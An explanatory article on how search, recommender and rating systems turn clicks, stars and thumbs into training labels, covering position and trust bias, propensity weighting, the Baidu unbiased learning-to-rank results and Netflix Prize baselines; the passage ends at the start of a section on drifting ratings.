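# Clicks, stars and thumbs as training labels: how relevance models learn from user feedback, and how this compares with reward modelling

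## How a reaction becomes a training label

Search engines, recommender systems and chatbots record how people respond to their output, such as when a searcher clicks the third result or a subscriber gives a film two stars. Companies turn many of these reactions into training data, examples from which a model learns to predict what people will want next. After the system shows something and the user responds or does nothing, a rule that an engineer wrote earlier converts the outcome into a number, called a *post-hoc label*. The model that learns from these labels is a *relevance model*, which here means any model that scores how well an item suits a query, a person or a conversation. In information retrieval, the study of search, the phrase can also mean, more narrowly, a probabilistic formula that estimates from the words in a document how likely the document is to be relevant to a query.

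### One event and four choices

On 15 November 2019, the Microsoft News website showed a reader seven headlines, and the reader clicked two of them. This event is a sample row in Microsoft's documentation for MIND, a public dataset for research on news recommendation. The row contains an event number, a scrambled user ID, the time, six articles the reader had clicked earlier, and the seven articles shown, each followed by a 1 if the reader clicked it or a 0 if not. According to Hugging Face's *MIND* page, the full log has more than 15 million such events from a million users.

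The row records the context, the items shown, the reaction and the time. It looks like finished training data because its 1s and 0s already reflect several decisions.

The label depends partly on which reaction counts. In MIND, only clicks count. The Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet released a similar log from the spring of 2023 that also records how many seconds readers spent on a page and how far they scrolled. The sample values in its documentation describe a reader who clicks an article, stays for 8 seconds and scrolls through 41% of it. A rule that counts clicks would label this visit 1, while one that requires 30 seconds of reading would label it 0.

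Social networks tend to keep many reactions and weigh them against each other. Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in 2023, including a file of these weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU CSMaP, reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author responded to 75 times as much. The code multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by its weight and adds the results. Counting only likes and replies, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 27, or about 0.13. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores about 0.30, so it ranks higher even though it is a quarter as likely to be liked.

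Logged reactions don't determine how much a reply should count, and platforms often change the weights they use. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. The code that X released in January 2026 predicted 15 reactions, including blocks, mutes and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. An unsigned blog post on a later release, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty. The post also attributes some of the large weights to how rare the reactions are. Without a large multiplier, for example, the predicted probability of a report would barely change the score, because people so rarely report posts.

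Turning a click into a label also requires deciding what the reader was reacting to. MIND assigns the click to the article, but the reader clicked before reading it and may have been responding to the headline or to the article's position on the page. People click more on items near the top whatever their relevance (position bias). Microsoft shuffled the order of the articles within each event, so the public data can't be used to work out how much position contributed. Other reactions are even harder to assign. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes an older scheme that sorts behaviour by the smallest thing it could be about. In that scheme, saving a post concerns the whole post, viewing its comments may concern only part of it, and searching the platform concerns a whole class of posts.

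MIND codes the five headlines that the reader did not click as 0, and a model trained on MIND will usually treat them as rejections, though they may not be. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a missing interaction need not mean dislike, since the person may never have come across the item. MIND records which headlines the site displayed, and the reader may not have seen all of them. Ekstra Bladet's log lists only articles that the site registered as seen. Even then, a reader who saw a headline and moved on may have already known the story or been short of time. An engineer can count a missing click as a negative label, drop it from the data, or treat it as an unknown for the model to fill in. The event has no information about the many thousands of articles that the site did not show at 10:22.

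The last step is to choose the form of the label. The event can be turned into seven *pointwise labels*, each about one article alone, with two articles marked as liked and five as not liked. It can also be turned into *pairwise preferences*, in which one article beat another in the same context. Pairing each of the two clicked articles with each of the five unclicked ones gives ten preferences. No pair ranks the two clicked articles against each other, because the reader gave no sign of which was better. The pairwise form assumes less than the pointwise form. It records only that the reader chose one article over another from that morning's selection, which is closer to what happened.

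### Scores and losses

A relevance model takes a context and an item and outputs a *score*, a single number that is higher for items predicted to do better. The score means little by itself, so to train on pointwise labels, engineers usually convert the score *s* into a probability *p* with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), which gives 50% for a score of zero and approaches 100% as the score rises.

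The *loss* then measures how badly the prediction fitted the label. For a yes-or-no label, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model put the chance of a click at 80%, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22, if the reader clicks, and −ln 0.2, about 1.61, if not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over millions of events to lower the average loss. Because training has no other measure of correctness, lowering the loss on wrong labels fits the model more closely to their mistakes.

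Pairwise training uses the same formula but replaces the single score with the difference between two scores. If the clicked article scores 2 and the unclicked one scores 1, the model gives a 73% probability to the choice the reader made, for a loss of about 0.31. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the loss, because only the difference matters. A reader who clicks on nearly everything therefore doesn't make every article look good. Reward models, which score a language model's responses, commonly learn from pairs in the same way.

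### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement a user gives deliberately, such as a star rating, a thumb or a heart. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the system treats as a judgement though the user did not intend it as one, such as a click, a purchase or the time spent on a video. Implicit feedback is usually seen as more plentiful than explicit feedback but harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* gives the standard examples of this difficulty, an accidental click and a purchase made as a gift.

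Explicit feedback can be less clear than it seems. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) notes that people may struggle to express a preference in words or numbers, especially for experiences that are hard to quantify. Only a small share of users give ratings, and Li and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that this skews the data towards expressive people.

The line between explicit and implicit feedback is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that many clicked and skipped on purpose to steer their feeds. The researchers call this *intentional implicit feedback*. Their study opens with a design student who quickly skips videos of a type she enjoys because her feed has become repetitive and she wants variety. A rule that treats a fast skip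 as dislike would misjudge her preferences. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the like button. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* counts it as explicit, while Li and colleagues at one point list it with clicking as implicit. By the definition used here, a like is explicit because the user presses the button to express a view.

### From a single query to a stored record

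The practice is older than the web. In the mid-1960s Joseph Rocchio, working on an experimental retrieval system called SMART, devised a way to improve a search by asking the searcher which of the first results were any good. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, set out the method. The system represents the query and every document as lists of numbers, one number for the weight of each term. After the searcher has marked some results, the system computes

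new query = α × old query + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the non-relevant documents)

where α, β and γ are settings that the designer picks. One pair of values that Salton and Buckley tested was 0.75 for β and 0.25 for γ, so that a good document pulled on the query harder than a bad one pushed.

Their small example has two terms, "retrieval" and "information", and a query with weights (0.7, 0.3). The searcher marks a document on information science, with weights (0.2, 0.8), as relevant, and the system averages the two to get a new query of (0.45, 0.55). The system scores a document by multiplying its weights by the query's, term by term, and adding the products. A competing document on retrieval systems, with weights (0.9, 0.1), scores higher than the marked document under the old query, 0.66 to 0.38, but lower under the new one, 0.46 to 0.53.

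That result slightly overstates the method's benefit, since the top-ranked document is the one the searcher had just marked. Before measuring improvement in their experiments, Salton and Buckley therefore removed every document the searcher had already seen, so that the method got credit only for finding new ones.

Rocchio's feedback changes only one query, so the next person to type the same words starts from scratch. By contrast, in GroupLens, a system for recommending articles on the Usenet discussion network, readers rated articles from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym, and servers passed the ratings around the network (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994, *GroupLens*). In one logged rating, a reader called Pseudo1 gave an article a 1 after looking at it for 12 seconds.

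The servers arranged the ratings in a large table with a column for each person and a row for each article. Most cells were empty, because the person had not looked at the article or had chosen not to rate it. GroupLens predicted the missing ratings rather than counting them as bad ones. It first measured how closely each pair of readers had agreed on articles both had rated, and then took a weighted average of other people's ratings of the new article. Readers who had usually agreed with the person moved the prediction towards their own rating, and those who had usually disagreed moved it the other way.

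A rating in such a system is stored, so it helps decide what other users see later and can be reinterpreted. GroupLens collected reading times but did not use them in its predictions, and Resnick and colleagues suggested that later versions might. Such reuse is possible only if the system logged the right data from the start. Storage also spreads mistakes, because a mistaken mark that would spoil one search in Rocchio's method now goes into every model trained on the record.

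### Noise and bias

The harm done by labelling errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Label noise* is random error, such as an accidental click, while *label bias* is error that consistently goes in the same direction. Collecting more feedback averages out the noise when comparing two items, but it doesn't correct bias.

Suppose that 60% of readers want article A and 50% want article B, but one reader in ten, at random, clicks an unwanted article or passes over a wanted one. The expected click rates become 58% for A and 50% for B. These errors narrow the gap, but A is still ahead. With 100 readers for each article, B will come out ahead by chance a little over one time in ten. With 10,000 readers each, this practically never happens.

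If A moves lower on the page, where only half the readers notice it, its expected click rate drops to 29%, against 50% for B. With 100 readers, B, the wrong article, already gets more clicks nearly every time. With 10,000 readers, the estimated rates are more precise, but the ranking is still wrong. Someone who knew that half the readers had missed A could double its rate to recover the 58%, but the clicks alone don't show how many readers missed it.

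Resnick and colleagues had already met a similar problem in 1994, when they wanted to compare rival methods of prediction. They realised that ratings gathered while one method was guiding readers would make a poor test of another, a problem later called selection bias. Readers would have rated only the articles the first method led them to, and the second might have led them to others they liked. They also noticed that if the first few ratings of an article are too high, more people read it and correct them, but if they are too low, the people who would have liked it may never read it, so the score stays low.

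For their next trial, the researchers planned to ask every participant to read and rate all the articles in a fixed training set, regardless of the predictions. Volunteers might agree to this, but search engine users will not read every result, so engineers have to use the clicks they already have to estimate which results users did not see.

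## Clicks in web search

Search companies traditionally paid trained assessors to grade results for relevance. The work is slow and expensive, and an assessor has to guess from a few typed words what the searcher wanted. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the person who typed the query. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) showed how to train a ranking model on clicks without any grades.

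### A clicked result beats the ones skipped above it

Joachims argued against labelling every clicked result relevant, citing figures from LASER, a search engine for the website of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER tried three ranking methods, over about 1,400 queries. People who judged the rankings found large differences in quality, but the average rank of clicked results was almost the same for all three methods (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Searchers apparently looked through the first ten or so links, whatever they were, and clicked on the most promising ones. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than others nearby, which can be true of a mediocre result in a bad list.

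Joachims's own example is a search for "support vector machine" in which the user clicked the links at ranks 1, 3 and 7. If the user read from the top, they saw link 2 before clicking link 3 and passed it over. His rule turns each decision of this kind into a pairwise preference, in which a clicked result beats every unclicked result above it. The three clicks yield five pairs:

- link 3 over link 2
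- link 7 over link 2
- link 7 over link 4
- link 7 over link 5
- link 7 over link 6

The click on link 1 gives no pairs, because nothing was above it. Links 8, 9 and 10 don't appear in any pair, since the user may not have read that far. Pairing every clicked link with every unclicked one, as in the Microsoft News example, would have given 21 preferences, so the rule discards about three-quarters of them as unreliable.

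To learn from the pairs, Joachims described each match between a query and a page by thousands of features, such as the page's rank in other search engines, its web domain, and how many words its title shared with the query. The model gives each feature a weight, and a page's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Joachims wanted the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order. Finding them exactly is intractable for large problems, so his method, the *ranking support vector machine* or ranking SVM, minimises a stand-in:

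½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum over all pairs of max(0, 1 − (winner's score − loser's score)))

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the winner's score leads by at least 1. If the winner leads by 0.2, the pair adds 0.8, and if it trails by 1, the pair adds 2. Penalizing the squared weights makes the model less likely to rely heavily on a feature that happened to fit a few clicks, and C sets the balance between this penalty and the pair losses. The logarithmic pairwise loss common in reward models behaves much the same way, except that it never quite reaches zero.

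Joachims tried the method on Striver, a search engine he had built that sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot and re-ranked the links they returned. About 20 researchers and students in an AI group at the University of Dortmund began using it on 31 October 2001. By 20 November they had entered 260 queries that led to at least one click, and he trained the model on these.

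For the test, which ran until 2 December, Striver merged the learned ranking with another ranking into a single list. At any point in the list, a user had seen almost the same number of top links from each ranking, and did not know which ranking a link came from. Of the 88 queries that compared the learned ranking with Google's, users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 and more of Google's on 13. The other 46 were ties or had no clicks. The learned ranking also beat MSNSearch, by 18 queries to 4, and a simple merger of the five engines' lists, by 21 to 9. All three differences were statistically significant.

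The win over the merged list is the most informative. Google's rank was one of the model's inputs, so the model could have beaten Google merely by pooling results from five engines. But the users were few and had similar interests. The model learned to favour pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, and that preference would be of little use to most people.

### Watching searchers' eyes

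Joachims's rule depends on people reading from the top and noticing what they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this with an eye-tracker at Cornell University in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They gave students ten questions to answer using Google, half asking for a particular web page and half for a fact. The first phase had 34 participants, and the tracker recorded usable data for 29.

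In a second phase with 22 new participants, 16 of whom had usable recordings, the researchers secretly reordered Google's results for some of the students before the page reached them. One group saw the normal order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything. Five judges separately viewed the same results in random order and ranked them by how promising they seemed.

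The students tended to read downwards. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time. The quality of the results also affected their behaviour. When the order was reversed, students looked at more results and clicked less often, with 0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80. The average rank of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03, but it should have moved much further down the page if students had judged purely by content.

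Part of the reason is that students trusted Google. They looked at the first two results about equally often, yet clicked the first far more. In the normal condition, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked the first alone 19 times and the second alone once. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked the first alone five times and the second alone twice. The pattern held in the group that saw the top two results swapped. When the second result was better, these students clicked the first alone ten times and the second alone seven times. Joachims and colleagues called this *trust bias*. It differs from the problem of unseen results because the students had seen both.

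The students also clicked on worse results when the whole list was worse, the same problem as with LASER. Both biases make it hard to treat a click as an absolute judgement, but comparisons between results on the same page are more reliable. The table gives the percentage of pairs from each labelling rule that agreed with the judges, where guessing would score 50%. The first two columns of figures use the judges' opinions of the summaries on the results page, and the last uses their opinions of the web pages themselves.

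| Labelling rule | Normal order, first phase | Reversed order | Web pages, whole second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result beats all skipped results above it | 80.8 | 83.0 | 78.2 |
| Last clicked result beats all skipped results above it | 83.1 | 84.6 | 80.9 |
| Clicked result beats a skipped result just above it | 82.3 | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| Clicked result beats an unclicked result just below it | 84.1 | 70.0 | 67.4 |
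| Later click beats earlier click | 67.2 | 28.6 | 64.3 |
| One judge compared with another | 89.5 | – | 86.4 |

Joachims's rule from 2002 comes within nine percentage points of the agreement between judges, and reversing the results did not make it less accurate. The rule about the result just below a click scores highest in the first column partly because it mostly produces pairs that agree with Google's order, which was good. Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who blindly clicked the first link every time would score 62.4% under this rule. The figures for reversed results come from only five students, and the one for later clicks has a margin of more than 27 points either way. A journal version of the research by Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that clicks also gave accurate preferences between results from separate lists when the user had rephrased a search.

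The pairs agree well with judges, but they are a biased sample. Every pair from the skip-above rule favours a lower result over a higher one, because the rule produces no pair from a click that confirms the existing order. In the example with clicks at ranks 1, 3 and 7, reversing the list would satisfy all five pairs. A model trained only on such pairs therefore tends to reverse the order the search engine showed. Joachims had guarded against this in 2002 by adding 50 artificial pairs for each clicked page, each ranking it above a random candidate page. These kept the model close to the original rankings, but they came from his own judgement about what was probably true rather than from user feedback.

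### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

A different repair keeps all the clicks, including those at the top, and corrects for how likely people were to see each result. It starts from a simple model of a click. A searcher clicks a result if they examine it and find it relevant, and the chance of examining it depends only on its rank:

probability of a click = (probability of examining that rank) × (probability that the result is relevant)

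The probability of examination is the *propensity*. If a result has propensity *p* and relevance *r*, its expected click rate is *p* × *r*. Counting each click as 1/*p* clicks gives an expected total of *p* × *r* / *p* = *r* per search, regardless of the result's position.

Suppose result A, at rank 1, is relevant to 40% of searchers, and every searcher examines it. Result B, at rank 5, is relevant to 60%, but only one searcher in five examines it. In 1,000 searches, A receives about 400 clicks and B about 120. Counting each click on B five times raises its total to 600, which correctly places it above A.

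*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) uses this idea to train a ranking model. Its loss is the sum of the ranks of all relevant results, so the loss is lower when those results are nearer the top. If a new ranking places B third and B is relevant to the searcher, B should add 3 to the loss. In the log, the searcher had a 0.2 probability of examining B, and clicked on it if they did. A click gives a weighted estimate of 3 / 0.2 = 15 and no click gives 0, so the average estimate is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, the correct value. The same calculation works for any new ranking, so engineers can use old clicks to evaluate rankings that no user has seen.

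This loss counts only relevant results, so the estimate uses only clicked results, and an engineer doesn't have to decide what a missing click means.

Joachims and colleagues trained a variant of the ranking SVM to score each clicked result above every other candidate for the query. The penalty for each failure is multiplied by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the user examined the clicked result. If this probability falls as one over the rank, clicks at ranks 1, 3 and 7 get relative weights of 1, 3 and 7. The click at rank 1, which gave no pairs under the old rule, now supports the existing order, so reversing the list no longer satisfies the training data.

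If searchers sometimes click irrelevant results or pass over relevant ones at random, these errors shift the estimates but don't change which ranking is best, as long as relevant results still get more clicks when examined and the error rates are the same at every rank. Trust bias violates the second condition, because people who trust the search engine are more likely to click a poor result at the top than one further down. Joachims and colleagues noted that a more detailed model could let the chance of clicking an examined result depend on its rank.

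The correction also fails for a relevant result with a propensity of zero, such as a page the search engine never showed, because it has no clicks to multiply.

Small propensities also make the estimates noisy. In the example above, the estimate for B was either 15 or 0, with a standard deviation of 6 around the true value of 3. If only one searcher in a hundred had examined B, the estimate would occasionally be 300 and otherwise 0. The average would still be 3, but the standard deviation would be about 30. Averaging over many searches reduces this error, but getting it down to 0.3 would take 400 searches in the first case and about 9,900 in the second. With fewer searches, a few chance clicks far down the page can dominate what the model learns.

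The usual remedy is *clipping*, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, no click gets a weight above 10. This makes the estimate steadier but wrong on average. In the one-in-a-hundred case, it would come to 0.3 instead of 3. Another remedy divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, so a huge weight raises both and partly cancels out. *CaliCausalRank* (2026) uses this second method to rank advertisements.

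Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks, where they knew the true relevance. A ranking SVM that treated clicks as relevance labels hardly improved with more data, because its errors were systematic. The weighted version kept improving and approached the quality of a model trained on complete human grades. With few clicks, the uncorrected model did better because the weighted estimates varied too much. The weighted model still worked well when the propensities were somewhat too high but did worse when they were too low, which is another reason to clip them.

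### Measuring what people see

Search engines can't track every user's eyes, so engineers have to estimate propensities from clicks as well. They can do this by showing the same result at two ranks. If a result gets clicks in 30% of searches at rank 1 and 12% at rank 4, its relevance hasn't changed, so searchers must examine rank 4 about 0.4 times as often as rank 1. Engineers need only this ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

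Joachims and colleagues did this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days the engine swapped its top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21. The lowest propensity they estimated was about 0.12, relative to the top rank. They then trained on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days, and compared rankings by mixing them in one list, as Striver had. The weighted model won 87 queries, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned ranking. It won 95, lost 60 and tied 102 against a model trained on the same clicks without weights. Those two models differed only in the correction, so this is good evidence that it helped on that site.

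Swapping results makes some searches slightly worse, so search companies have looked for less disruptive methods. Many engines already show the same result at different ranks because they test several ranking systems at once, so engineers can compare its click rates at those ranks. Another approach is to learn relevance and propensity together. In the *two-tower model*, one neural network scores the result's content and a second scores its position, and sometimes also the device type or the height of the result on the screen. During training, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. Engineers then drop the second network and rank by the content score alone. Airbnb and the Russian search company Yandex have used such models for search.

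### The Baidu results

For years, most of the evidence for these corrections came from simulations. Researchers took results that experts had graded, generated clicks with a model like the one above, and checked whether a correction could remove the bias they had added. The Chinese search company Baidu made a harder test possible when it released a log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, together with expert grades for about 7,000 queries. In the tests published with the data, none of four well-known corrections did significantly better overall than ignoring position bias.

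In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected that the original experiments had not tested the corrections fairly. The earlier team had taken its propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks. Over a fifth of the documents in the log were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for. A random ordering of the graded documents scored better than every model in the original comparison.

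Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and estimated the propensities with four methods, which produced similar results. Searchers' attention fell steeply from the top of the page, so there was substantial bias to correct. They then trained models on about 1.8 million sessions, with and without corrections, and scored them by discounted cumulative gain, which sums the experts' grades for the top ten results, giving less weight to those lower on the page.

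The corrections made little difference. A model using a pointwise loss and features from a language model the researchers had trained scored 7.55 without correction. Weighting clicks by inverse propensity lowered this to 7.44, while the best correction raised it to 7.66. Switching to LambdaRank, a pairwise loss that gives more weight to mistakes near the top, raised the uncorrected score to 8.23, and adding a correction brought it to 8.22. When the team trained whole language models on the clicks instead of using fixed features, some corrections made the scores much worse. The best of those models scored 8.48 without any correction.

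Every pointwise model with a correction predicted clicks more accurately than the uncorrected model. The corrections had captured the position bias, but this did not improve the models' results when they were judged by the experts' grades. All of the models also did worse than BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with adjustments for rare words and long documents. BM25 scored 9.54 without any training. Some of the models had BM25 scores among their inputs, and training on clicks made them worse than BM25 alone.

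Hager and colleagues offer several possible explanations but don't claim to know which are right. The models learned from the ten results that Baidu showed, whereas the experts graded documents from the top 1,000. Nearly all the results shown contain the right words, so a model may have had little chance to learn how much those words matter. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training clicks. Baidu's ranking was already strong, which limits what its clicks can add. The experts may also have valued different things from the searchers, who had a task to finish and might already have tried other queries.

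These results contradict the live test on scientific articles less directly than they seem to, because that test used clicks to decide which ranking was better, while the Baidu test used experts. Correcting for position can recover the clicks a result would get if position had no effect. But if experts and searchers disagree about what deserves a click, no weighting by position will make click-based rankings match the experts' judgments. The Baidu study does show that success in simulations poorly predicted success on this log, since the simulations generated clicks from the same grades later used to score the models.

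### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examines a report that two-tower models get worse as the search engine that collects their clicks gets better. One cause is that a good search engine may rarely change the order of its results. Suppose that result A always appears first and gets clicks in 20% of searches, while result B always appears second and gets clicks in 10%. The two results may be equally good, with half as many people looking at the second rank, or everyone may look at both and A may be twice as good. Both explanations fit the clicks perfectly, and collecting more searches with the same order would not help tell them apart.

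Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke proved that two-tower models can separate relevance from position only if some results appear at several ranks, or if results at different ranks have similar features. A chain of shared results or similar features linking all the ranks is enough, so not every result has to appear at every rank. They found that even when the separation is possible, a strong search engine can magnify the errors of a model that describes users imperfectly, and they proposed reweighting the training examples to reduce this.

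The Baidu log probably passes the basic test, since four ways of estimating its propensities agreed. But Baidu did not move its results at random. If it moved a result up for users who were more likely to want it, some of the difference in click rates between positions would come from that extra relevance rather than from position.

A click on one result may also depend on clicks on the others. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the Baidu sessions with any clicks have exactly one, and only 1.2% have more than two. This is consistent with people stopping once they have found what they need, even if they can see other relevant results. A model that ignores this will treat the missing clicks as evidence that those results are irrelevant. The paper's correction performed significantly better on the Baidu data than the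 earlier methods it was compared with, and is one of the more encouraging results since 2024.

Niu, Yan and Wen (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, point out that most corrections assume an average user, and they propose propensities that depend on who is searching. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticises most existing methods for folding all of a user's behaviour, including trust in the search engine, into a single propensity. A single propensity would be enough if trust raised clicks on good and bad results in the same proportion. But if trust mainly adds clicks on bad results at the top, dividing by a propensity can't remove them.

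The simple model of examination times relevance is still widely used despite all this. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, call it foundational and aim to make it represent its uncertainty better. Existing methods usually give a single number for a result's relevance, whether it is based on ten clicks or ten thousand. The new model gives a range of plausible values for each relevance and each propensity. An engineer could then see which results still need testing at another rank before trusting the scores. No correction yet reliably turns Baidu's clicks into the rankings that experts prefer.

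### Clicks as inputs, thumbs as labels

Search engines that can afford human grades can use both grades and clicks. In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais (2006) used clicks as an input to the model and kept human judgements as the labels. The Microsoft researchers collected more than 12 million interactions with a major search engine over eight weeks, from users who had agreed to share them. They randomly sampled 3,000 queries, for which human judges had graded more than 83,000 results on a six-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect".

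For each query and result, they averaged the behaviour of everyone who had made that search. The features included how often people clicked, how long they stayed on the page, and whether they also clicked the result above or below. Some features recorded how far the behaviour differed from normal. If results at rank 3 usually get clicks in 10% of searches and one gets 25%, the feature's value is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the usual rate deals with position bias without estimating how many people looked at the result.

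Agichtein and colleagues tried two ways of using the behaviour. The simpler way ranks results by behaviour alone and then merges that ranking with the original one, giving each result a score of

*w* / (behaviour rank + 1) + 1 / (original rank + 1)

where *w* sets how much behaviour counts. With *w* at 3, a result that was fifth originally but first by behaviour scores 1.67, and overtakes one that was first originally but fourth by behaviour, which scores 1.10. The second way adds the behaviour features to the hundreds that the ranking model already uses and trains everything together on the human grades, so the grades determine what a long visit or an unexpected click is worth.

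Behaviour data improved the accuracy of competitive ranking methods by as much as 31%. Only queries that people had made before could benefit, and more than half of the queries to web search engines were unique. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel later gave this as a reason to train on individual clicks, because a model that learns from general features can apply what it has learned to new queries. Agichtein's approach also needs human grades, so it still depends on the assessors' idea of relevance and includes the cost of their work.

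In *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results*, another Microsoft team (Kim, Teevan and Craswell, 2016) asked users of a large commercial search engine to rate results they had clicked. When someone returned from a result with the browser's back button, a prompt appeared for a thumbs up or thumbs down and a comment. A rule that treats every click as a sign of relevance would have labelled all the rated results relevant, including those that got a thumbs down.

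The thumbs differed significantly from the grades that trained assessors gave. This supports a suspicion that Hager and colleagues raised about Baidu eight years later, that experts and searchers value different things. The thumbs also cast doubt on a common way of cleaning up clicks, which counts a click as satisfied if the visitor stays for at least 30 seconds. Kim and colleagues found that the dividing line between thumbs down and thumbs up was 87 seconds. The 30-second rule would therefore count a one-minute visit as a success, although the visitor was more likely disappointed.

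The new threshold has a selection bias of its own. The prompt appeared only when people went back to the results page, so it missed anyone who found the answer and closed the window. Searchers who return may be less satisfied than those who don't, so 87 seconds could be too strict for visits in general.

It is also unclear how much it helps to ask people for judgements during a search. *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments* (Jiang, He and Allan, 2017) compared several kinds of judgement with searchers' ratings of their experience. Judgements made during the search had no clear advantage over those made without that context, but asking about more than one aspect of a result consistently helped. The time people spent on a page predicted only some of those aspects, and adding their later actions in the session improved the predictions for all of them.

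## Star ratings and thumbs at Netflix

A star rating seems the easiest kind of feedback to turn into a label, because the user has already supplied a number. For years Netflix asked customers to rate films from one to five stars, and its recommender, Cinematch, predicted how they would rate films they had not yet rated. In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch, and released more than 100 million ratings for contestants to learn from.

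### The Netflix Prize

*The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes Koren's part of the winning entry, which used ratings of 17,770 films from 480,189 anonymous customers. As in GroupLens, most of the possible ratings were missing, here about 99% of some 8.5 billion. The models it describes learned only from the ratings customers gave, which leaves open whether the films people skipped resemble the ones they rated.

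Netflix set aside about 4.2 million ratings for testing, taking the last nine from each customer, or fewer from people who had rated little. It gave contestants the answers to one part for practice. Scores on a second part determined each team's place on a public leaderboard, and scores on a third part, which Netflix never disclosed, decided the winner. The limit of nine meant that people who seldom rated counted for much more in the test than in the training data. This made the test harder, but a working recommender has to serve those people too.

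The contest measured accuracy by *root mean squared error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If a model misses three ratings by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the squares are 0.25, 0.25 and 4, their average is 1.5, and the RMSE is about 1.22. This is higher than the average miss of 1 star because squaring gives larger misses more weight.

Contestants generally trained their models on squared error as well. This loss treats the stars as evenly spaced, so the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five. It is also lowest, on average, when the model predicts the mean rating. If half the people with a certain history would give a film five stars and half would give it one, the best prediction is three, even though none of them would give that rating.

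### The same four stars from two people

Some people rate generously and others harshly, and some films please nearly everyone. Koren's models account for these differences before they consider anybody's taste:

predicted rating = overall mean + user offset + film offset

In his example, the mean over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less, so the baseline prediction for Joe's rating of the film is 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9.

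If Joe gives *Titanic* four stars, 0.1 above his baseline, he liked it about as much as expected. Ann usually gives 0.6 stars more than the average, so her baseline for the film is 4.8. If she also gives it four stars, her rating is 0.8 below her baseline, which suggests she was disappointed. A model trained on the raw ratings, without adjusting for these baselines, would treat Joe and Ann as having liked the film equally.

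Offsets estimated from a few ratings are unreliable, so Koren shrank them towards zero. In one version, he added up how far a film's ratings were above or below the mean and divided the total by the number of ratings plus 25. A film with five ratings, each one star above the mean, gets an offset of 5/30, or about 0.17. With 1,000 such ratings, it gets 1,000/1,025, or about 0.98.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the part of a rating that depends on the match between this person and this film. The usual way to predict that part is *matrix factorization*, which gives every film and every user a short list of numbers called factors. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Suppose there are two factors that happen to correspond to romance and spectacle, with *Titanic* at (0.9, 0.8) and Joe at (−0.5, 0.25). The match is −0.45 + 0.20 = −0.25, which lowers Joe's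 prediction from 3.9 to 3.65. Real models learn the factors from the ratings, typically 20 to 200 of them, and many have no obvious meaning. Training minimises

sum over known ratings of (rating − prediction)² + λ × (sum of all squared offsets and factors)

where λ, like the weight penalty in the ranking SVM, discourages the model from fitting the quirks of a few ratings.

The user offset makes the predicted ratings more accurate but doesn't improve the recommendations, because it adds the same amount to every film. Joe's films stay in the same order whether his offset is −0.3 or +0.6. With fixed offsets alone, everyone gets the same ranking. Pairwise training avoids this problem because the user offset cancels out when the model compares two films for the same user.

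### Ratings that drift

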